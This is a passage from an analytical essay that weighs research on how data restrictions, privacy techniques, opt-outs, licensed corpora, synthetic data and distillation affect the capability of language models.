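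Chai and Xiong (2026) are less optimistic in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, which directly compares repeated training with training on fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when models had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when they had 300. The results conflict less than they seem to, because where the loss curve is flat, text worth half as much can produce nearly the same loss.

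The fitted curve also has a limit to useful compute, which the older formula does not. With half a billion unique tokens, the curve reached its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and just over five passes through the data. More compute beyond that point made the model worse, at least under the one training recipe used.

The developer who lost 8% of 15 trillion tokens can restore the original token count by training on about 9% of the remaining text a second time, and a second pass is nearly as useful as new text. However, repetition can't bring back a subject that has disappeared from the data.

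### Using computing power to save data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples each year. The paper examines how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing.

The researchers trained their models on 200 million tokens. With the usual recipe, more passes over the text and more parameters helped at first and then hurt, because the models started memorizing the text. It helped a great deal to increase weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and to average the predictions of several separately trained models. The researchers estimated that, with unlimited computing, combining these changes would match the usual recipe on 5.17 times as much data.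 The five models they trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, together matched the usual recipe on 3.75 times as much.

Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but the team kept 83% of the improvement by training one small model on text generated by a group of eight. They also tried the approach when training an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion.

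Two hundred million tokens is tiny by commercial standards. The method was tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and the results were extrapolated from there, so the fivefold saving may not hold at 15 trillion. Still, a developer can clearly replace some data with computing power, which weakens the argument for permissive access and favors whoever has the most chips. It doesn't help a start-up with little data and little computing power.

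### How much public text is left

According to Elon Musk, AI developers have already used up all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes that the supply has peaked. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* replies that developers have built almost all of their models from the public web, which is only part of what people have written.

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the amount of text on an average page, which gives roughly 500 trillion tokens. It assumes that 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use, then adjusts upwards because developers can train on the same text several times. The resulting effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval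 of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so multiplying it by another four passes would count the benefit twice.

They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Companies often train smaller models on more text than the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run, and this would use up the stock sooner. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but it revised the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and scientific papers, and that repetition did little harm.

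Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not, because developers could turn to images, video and synthetic data. It also predicted that specialist data would become more valuable.

Some human-written text was never on the web. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reports that a book-database firm is offering AI laboratories printed books from before 2022, which are free of machine-written text, in lots of a thousand to a million. Copyright is the main legal constraint on the supply of these books, and loosening the GDPR would not increase that supply.

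The shortage also varies by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese makes up a similar share of the web's text, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before any filtering, less than half of what Llama 3 used. This counts against describing China as the Saudi Arabia of data, since records of shopping and travel add little to the stock of public text. The Chinese government now plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, relying on the state to supply data rather than on weaker privacy law.

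### If private data becomes the margin

The best case for permissive access starts from this shortage. If every leading laboratory has already trained on the same public text, that text gives none of them an advantage, and data that others can't get sets them apart.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all the private text would postpone the data shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, which together with a generous estimate for the indexed web makes about 3 quadrillion. They also doubt that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, the quality is probably lower than that of web pages, and rival companies hold the data. There is also little reason to try, since under the scaling law, tripling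 a dataset of 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.01 with the 2022 constants and by 0.003 with the re-estimate. Both figures are extrapolated so far beyond the measured range that they show only the order of magnitude.

A better argument is that additional data could cover subjects the web covers poorly. *A Stargate for Data*, a July 2026 essay by willdepue, points out that today's models perform worst in fields where the web has little useful material and the knowledge is held within companies or in people's heads, such as accounting, medicine and legal advice. It predicts that models would be as good at many of these tasks as they are at programming if developers had comparable data. This could be true despite the scaling law, which describes the effect of adding more text of the same kind. A hospital's records of how its doctors revised a diagnosis are a different kind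 of text, and a developer may have almost no data for that task, which is where additional data helps most.

willdepue adds that the last few gains may be worth the most. A dataset that improves a model by 1% is worth a great deal if it turns a system that does 99% of a job into one that does all of it. Leading models have resembled one another because their developers trained on much the same internet, and the essay expects them to diverge as each laboratory collects its own material: "Data is going to be a major moat." It puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. It also warns that China could organize data collection on a national scale.

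This is a serious case for the value of private data, but a much weaker one for permissive privacy law. The methods willdepue proposes are mostly commercial, such as licensing datasets, buying companies and paying experts to write difficult tasks. Businesses may also refuse to sell. A reader commenting on the essay argues that firms with rare knowledge would be foolish to let a laboratory turn it into something their competitors can rent. Privacy law controls part of this supply, such as patients' files and customers' conversations, but it doesn't cover an engineering firm's design reviews if they contain nothing about identifiable people. Developers in both Paris and San Francisco have to buy those from their owner.

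## What models lose when restricted data is left out

Newspapers, medical publishers and technical forums are prominent among the websites that block AI crawlers, so the restricted text isn't a random sample of the web. The scaling law alone therefore can't predict what a model loses without that text, because a few percent of the tokens could supply much of the model's information about medicine or elections.

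### The data compliance gap

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, and from mid-2023 many named AI companies' crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured what a developer loses by respecting these requests. The researchers made a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. They applied the blocks retroactively, so they removed even a page crawled in 2015 if its owner blocked AI crawlers later. The second version had 8% fewer tokens.

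Measuring the data compliance gap exactly requires training two models from scratch, one with the restricted pages and one without them. An approximation that takes less compute is to train one model on filtered data, then continue its training in two separate runs, one with more filtered data and one with the restricted pages added back.

Using the exact method, the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and gave them ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained on filtered data averaged 42.8%. The filtered model's lead comes from a single test, WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5% and the unfiltered model scored 52.2%. WinoGrande has two possible answers per question, so guessing would give 50%. On the other nine tests, the unfiltered model was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. The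 average gap is close to zero with or without WinoGrande, but both models also scored about 20% on a test with five options per question, which is no better than guessing. Models this weak have learned little from any page, so comparing them provides little evidence about the value of specialist pages.

Both models also trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens from collections that hold trillions, so the experiment tests only the loss of particular sources. The scaling law covers the effect of having less text overall.

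To test what would happen if every newspaper opted out, the team removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, about another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model. It averaged 42.6% and did no worse on political claims or on facts that change over time, where newspapers ought to help most.

The gap is small partly because other sites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.35% of documents shared a run of 50 words with something on the New York Times website. In the filtered collection, 0.27% still did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained after the newspaper's own site was removed. For Medical Xpress, a medical news site, nine tenths remained. A developer who respects robots.txt still gets these copies, so the gap accurately measures what that developer loses. It doesn't show that the articles have no value for training, and models could lose more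 under a law that covered every copy.

On Pinocchio, a set of factual claims for models to judge, the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on claims based on tables, lists and databases, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues think the first loss came from missing scientific and biomedical pages, which contain many tables, and the second from missing newspapers.

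The clearest loss was in medicine. Using the method that needed less compute, the team added back about 10 billion tokens from nine medical sites, including WebMD, JAMA Network and BioMed Central, to a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in all. Its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on claims about science and public health. Scores in unrelated subjects moved by up to 1.3 points in the same experiments, so the 1.6-point gain in biomedical research is barely larger than the noise. Adding back news, or mathematics and science, had no consistent effect.

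A developer can lawfully recover some of the missing medical data. Many of BioMed Central's open-access papers are also in PubMed Central, a US government archive that allows bulk downloads. WebMD's articles are not available from a similar archive.

The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in New York Times articles. The unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered one 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be chance. After training on 1.7 trillion tokens, a filtered model reached 30.2%, so more training on permitted text made up for the missing Times articles, at least at this low level of knowledge. Fan and colleagues caution that larger models memorize more and might gain more from the restricted pages.

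### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter rule than respecting opt-outs is to use a page only if the copyright owner has given permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. They also left out text written by models that had trained on unlicensed data.

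The researchers then trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from one of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, did best on most tests. The model trained on the Common Pile did best on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and ARC, but clearly worse on tests about everyday situations. The researchers point out that one of these tests depends heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

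Opt-outs had almost the opposite effect, removing medical publishers and leaving a larger share of personal blogs. The capabilities a model loses depend on whose writing the rule excludes, so a result for one rule is weak evidence about another.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The models Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

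That difference in training data would be hard to close with openly licensed data alone. The Common Pile holds roughly two trillion tokens. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data, training on two trillion tokens any number of times is equivalent to training on at most 32 trillion fresh tokens.

The supply is much smaller in other languages. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) describe *The German Commons* as the largest collection of openly licensed German text. It contains 154.56 billion tokens, about a thirteenth of the Common Pile. Nearly half of it is news, almost all from historical newspaper archives, the largest of which runs from 1671 to 1994. Scientific text makes up 0.54%, so a model trained only on this collection would have very little material on modern medicine.

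Most work on openly licensed data in 2026 used small models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile, which did better than other open models of its size but worse than the larger Comma models. Two other papers tested permissively licensed data in post-training. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points when a model was fine-tuned on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles in a set of 2,657. This restriction removed nearly half the examples, so the loss may come from the smaller quantity of data as much as from the licences. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a 1.7-billion-parameter model tuned on permissively licensed instructions with the version tuned by the model's own developer. The permissively tuned model averaged 37.0% on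 multilingual tests and 29.1% on English ones, compared with 36.4% and 29.3% for the developer's version.

### Apertus

The largest test of opt-outs so far is Apertus, a pair of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. Like Fan and colleagues, they applied the opt-outs of January 2025 retroactively, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They also used only permissively licensed code and filtered out the most toxic documents in nine languages.

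The table compares the larger model with two models whose developers publish the model but not its training data. The first three rows show scores before post-training. The last row shows scores after post-training and uses Llama 3.3 instead of Llama 3.1.

| Average or test, % | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1/3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
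| Factual knowledge | 58.9 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| MMLU (part of factual knowledge) | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

The larger Apertus model matched Llama 3.1, then 14 months old, in language understanding but trailed it by almost eight points in factual knowledge. Missing data alone may not explain the gap, because the smaller Apertus model followed the same data rules and averaged 56.9% on factual knowledge, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 53.2%. Larger models may gain more from restricted pages, as Fan and colleagues suspected, or the larger training run may have gone less well. The Apertus team's main hypothesis is that the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was too low. In mathematics and coding, Apertus also trailed because most competitors had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and it had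 not.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) added that kind of training in October 2026 and kept the same rules on data. The models also trained on two to four trillion more tokens, including images and audio. Scores rose on nearly every benchmark, and letting the smaller model reason before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The smaller model also followed instructions better than every other model in the comparison, including those with undisclosed data. Much of the first version's weakness therefore came from how the team had trained it.

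Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are less capable than those with undisclosed data, and that the most capable models are proprietary. No developer has yet trained a model under these rules with the resources of a leading commercial laboratory, so no one knows how much less capable the rules would make a model at that level.

### Removing personal data

None of these experiments directly tests the effects of privacy law. A robots.txt file records what a site owner wants, and an open licence records what a copyright owner allows, but the page may be about someone else. For example, a local newspaper may let crawlers copy its report on a baker's bankruptcy even if the baker objects. The experiments also used only public text, so they can't measure the value of purchase records or hospital files.

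Developers remove some personal data from public text. The Apertus team searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. It left mathematics and code alone because number patterns there caused too many false matches. The Common Pile team masked phone numbers as well. Such redaction probably reduces capability very little, because a model can usually predict an email address only by having memorized it, and few useful tasks depend on that. Comma matched models of its own size and budget despite the redaction.

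However, personal data under the GDPR is a much wider category. It includes a politician's voting record and a footballer's injuries as well as the baker's bankruptcy. Removing all of it would remove much of the record of recent history, and none of these teams attempted that.

Redaction also protects people less reliably than one might expect. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 random prompts and counted how many of the addresses it produced.

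Adding more people's addresses to the training data made the existing ones easier to extract. When the researchers went from including a tenth of the addresses to including all of them, the number they could extract from that original tenth rose more than sevenfold. When they deleted every address the model had output and retrained it, the new model output different ones, which the first had been close to memorizing. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

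The model also sometimes revealed an address only after later training on similar names. When the researchers removed the later text that overlapped with 177 such addresses, the model revealed only 10 of them.

These results come from fine-tuning, where a model trains intensively on a small dataset, and the effect may be weaker in pretraining. But they suggest that deleting the data of individuals who object, as Meta does for European users, can leave other people's data more exposed. Removing a whole category of data, as the Apertus team did with email addresses, avoids this problem.

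### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a search for sensitive strings. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models that training could produce. The procedure is differentially private if

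Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 0, and with δ also zero, a record would have no influence at all, and the model could learn nothing from any record. At ε = 2, including a record can make any given outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

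The training program calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of each change, adds the changes together and then adds random noise to the total. The model still learns facts that appear in thousands of records, but the noise hides most facts that appear only once. This protects someone's home address, although it also prevents the model from learning an obscure chemical reaction.

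*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely in this way, with ε at most 2. The table compares it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

| Test, % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
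| TriviaQA: factual recall | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The loss is largest in factual recall, as the method would suggest. Privacy explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a model that has learned fewer facts may also make up more false ones.

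The method is also expensive. Noise does less damage when the program averages over more records, so each step of VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 passages, or 530 million tokens. Fan and colleagues used about 2 million per step for a slightly larger model. A small European company would find this harder to afford than Google did.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization of its training data. When researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

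VaultGemma's formal privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage in its training data, not to each person. Privacy budgets add up when the same text appears in several passages. The team sometimes sampled the same document as many as seven times, which raises the effective ε from 2 to 14 for a document that fits in one passage. With an ε of 14, including the document could make an outcome up to 1.2 million times as likely, so the guarantee is very weak. Someone whose name appears on hundreds of web pages gets even less formal protection, though the test for leaks suggests that the actual risk is far below these limits.

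Apertus used a technique that gives up less training data, called the Goldfish objective. During training, the program skips a small share of the tokens when it calculates the loss, and it skips the same ones each time a passage comes up. The model therefore never learns to fill those gaps and can't easily recite the whole passage. This excluded about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the technique by planting passages from old books in the data. They report that it prevented word-for-word recall even after the model had seen a passage 128 times, without reducing its performance on other tasks. A model can still learn a fact and restate it, so the technique protects the wording of a newspaper article better than it protects private information such as a patient's diagnosis.

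### How likely are leaks in practice?

Some researchers think these precautions guard against an exaggerated threat. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that most published attacks would achieve little in the real world, so differential privacy, which can cut accuracy by ten points or more, is often unnecessary.

The most common attack is meant to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose Alice uses it on her neighbour Neil and finds that the data included someone of his age, job and postcode. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could be someone else's, so Neil can deny that it is his. If the data does cover everyone, Alice learns nothing by finding Neil in it. She could still discover his income, but only if everyone who matches his description earns about the same. As an important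 exception, Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the data has the same disease.

Another kind of attack tries to reconstruct the training data. Testing every possible text would take far too much computation, and an attacker who produces a plausible text has no original to compare it with. Domingo-Ferrer also cites experiments in which membership attacks on pretrained language models did barely better than guessing.

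The argument is persuasive for membership inference attacks, but less so for text that a model reproduces. Borkar and colleagues obtained email addresses using only ordinary prompts. An attacker can also check many kinds of personal data without the original dataset, for instance by writing to the address or calling the number. In the experiments where pretrained models were hard to attack, fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. Companies tend to use customers' conversations and specialist records for fine-tuning, so the risk is greatest for the data that people most want to protect.

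Domingo-Ferrer also writes that EU rules implicitly treat releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data. This overstates the European position, because the European Data Protection Board accepts that some trained models are anonymous. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer would need evidence that attacks on it fail.

How much capability a model loses to privacy law therefore depends partly on the proof regulators demand. The GDPR does not require differential privacy. If regulators accept tests in which determined attempts to extract training data fail, a developer may be able to pass with redaction and a technique like the Goldfish objective, which seem to reduce capability only slightly, judging by Apertus. If regulators insisted on a mathematical guarantee, developers would for now have to accept scores closer to VaultGemma's.

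## Whether curation and synthetic data can replace access

Fan and colleagues removed restricted pages from a training set and did nothing to make up for the loss. A real developer would try to. Premise 3, that rivals under stricter law cannot replace the data, depends on how much of the loss such a developer could recover.

### Choosing better pages

A raw web crawl is full of menus, spam and near-duplicate pages. Developers remove the worst of it with simple rules, for instance by dropping pages where few lines end with a full stop. Many then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each remaining page, and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

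In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much page selection helps. They gathered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, kept the model and training recipe the same, and changed only which pages they used. The best classifier relied on little more than which words appear next to each other. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages, to estimate which group a new page resembles. From the pages that had passed simple filtering rules, they then kept the 10% that scored as most similar to the good text.

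The result depended heavily on the examples of good text. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks for models with 7 billion parameters. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Examples of good text given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| No classifier (RefinedWeb, a collection cleaned by rules) | 36.9 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages that Reddit users had linked to | 34.7 |
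| Wikipedia, linked pages and books together | 37.5 |
| Model-written answers to instructions, plus popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 |

With the winning filter and some added mathematics and code, a model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% after training on 15 trillion, about six times as much text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers mixed in Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts. This raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for models trained on three less filtered collections, but lowered the score by 1.2 points for the researchers' own collection. On tests of this general kind, the extra sources did not improve data that was already well filtered.

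FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Fan and colleagues used, was built in a similar way. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the grades. They ran it over 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on the selected pages raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its ARC score from 46% to 57%.

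Selection reduces coverage of some subjects. The researchers had told Llama to look for school-level knowledge, and the filtered collection contains a smaller share of pages about business, finance and law. Those are close to the professional subjects that willdepue thinks the web already covers too thinly, and a filter cannot add pages that the crawl never contained.

Filters are still improving. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied a further filter to the already heavily filtered DataComp-LM collection. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data scored 58.1% on average, compared with 55.6% for one trained on pages picked at random from the same collection.

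Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough computing power. They trained models on a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample after enough passes over it. The strictest filter could be expected to do worse because it left only about 14 million tokens, but filters that kept between a quarter and a half of the text also did worse. Larger models also benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page.

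This suggests that filtering saves computing power more than it replaces data. The saving should last for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240 trillion tokens would start to beat a filtered version at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for a training run is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The crossover is about 160,000 times higher, and if training compute quadruples every year, it will take more than eight years to grow that much. The data that becomes useful at that point is Common Crawl, which developers in both strict and permissive countries can download.

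### Rewriting web pages

A developer can also use a small model to rewrite one page in several forms. A page about volcanoes might become a list of questions and answers, a summary, a table or a tutorial. The facts stay the same, but the new versions state them in fewer words or in a form closer to how people use chatbots. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, estimates in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that less than 3% of web text is conversational.

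Nvidia applied this rewriting method to about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used it for Kimi K2 and compared it with repeating the original text. Moonshot's 2025 report on the model lists a score of 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten training passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritings.

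DatologyAI reports larger savings. Its researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. The model trained on BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, against 61.1% with Nvidia's rewritten text and 56.6% with RedPajama, a web collection with little curation. The BeyondWeb model reached RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, or 7.7 times fewer. That figure overstates the benefit of rewriting. DatologyAI started from a high-quality subset of the DataComp-LM collection, so some of the saving must come from choosing better pages.

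Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared rewritten text with a stronger baseline, the well-filtered web pages of the DataComp-LM collection. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The baseline scored 13.8 on their scale, while Nvidia's rewritten text, which had clearly beaten RedPajama, scored 13.5. Of Nvidia's five styles of rewriting, only varied questions and answers beat the baseline, at 14.6. The researchers' own formats scored higher, with 15.3 for turning pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions and 14.8 for turning them into tables. Rewriting therefore adds something to good filtering, but much less than the comparison with RedPajama suggests.

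Commercial developers already use the method on a large scale. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text, more than three times the size of the Common Pile.

### Model collapse

People often object that models get worse when trained on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they gave the ninth model a passage about medieval church architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

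When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in a thousand mentions a certain kidney disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand new pages, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those pages cannot learn that the disease exists. Each model also makes its own mistakes, which the next model learns as facts.

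The outcome is different if the developer keeps the real data. When Shumailov's team retained a tenth of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the reason for a simple statistical model, linear regression, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Let e be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. If each generation's output replaces the previous dataset, the error after n generations is

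n × e

If each generation's output joins the earlier data, the error is at most

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65e. After a hundred generations, replacement multiplies the error by 100 and accumulation by about 1.6. In the second case the real data never leaves the training set, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The team saw the same pattern in small language models.

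Developers who rewrite web pages follow the safer procedure of mixing the results with original text. Niklaus and colleagues filled half of each training set with original web text and concluded that it was necessary. DatologyAI's comparisons also used mixtures. For premise 3, this means that synthetic text can extend a supply of real text but not replace it. A developer with a few thousand permitted pages on kidney disease can get more out of them by rewriting, but faithful rewriting can't supply information on the disease if publishers have blocked all such pages.

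### Problems that a program can check

Some training needs hardly any text from the web. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with a known solution, and uses the program's marks as the reward. In one widely used method, from DeepSeek, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets the weight

(r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

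where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing, so the developer needs problems of suitable difficulty.

DeepSeek applied this training to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025). Apertus 1.5 gained from similar training while its developers kept to their strict data rules.

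Equations contain no personal data, so privacy law hardly affects this method. Copyright may matter when problems come from textbooks, but a model can also write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming problems and checked its answers by running the code.

The method is limited by what a program can check. A program can verify a proof, but it can't judge whether a doctor broke bad news well. In many professions, the only reliable check is what happened afterwards. To grade a model's diagnosis, for example, a developer needs to know what the patient turned out to have, and so still needs medical records, which are subject to privacy law.

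### Distillation

An outsider distills a stronger model by sending it many questions, keeping the good answers and training another model to imitate them. The gain can be large. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems after DeepSeek trained it on examples produced with R1, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same model directly on checkable problems.

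A small set of synthetic examples may be enough to replace access to more data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation, or training on another model's answers, could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

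In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the campaigns began in late 2024. The agencies say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers to get around regional blocks. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". China dismissed the claims (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

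Some dates in the advisory conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. Those two models could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1, which made the company famous.

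How much distillation contributes is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. The volume of text can't settle this. Five billion tokens would be only 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token training set, but the Shanghai researchers thought a few thousand examples were worth collecting. Distillation can plausibly account for much of a model's skill at reasoning or writing code, but it has to start from a capable pretrained model.

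If the US official is right, Chinese companies caught up by using the outputs of American models, in breach of the American developers' terms of service, rather than by using China's records of shopping and travel. Chinese privacy law would then have had little to do with it, and the case for permissive data access would lose its best example.

Access to a stronger model can also end. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. A European developer that respects such terms would have to distil from a model whose licence allows it. The distilled model may also acquire traits of the original model that are not visible in the training examples.

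### What the substitutes inherit

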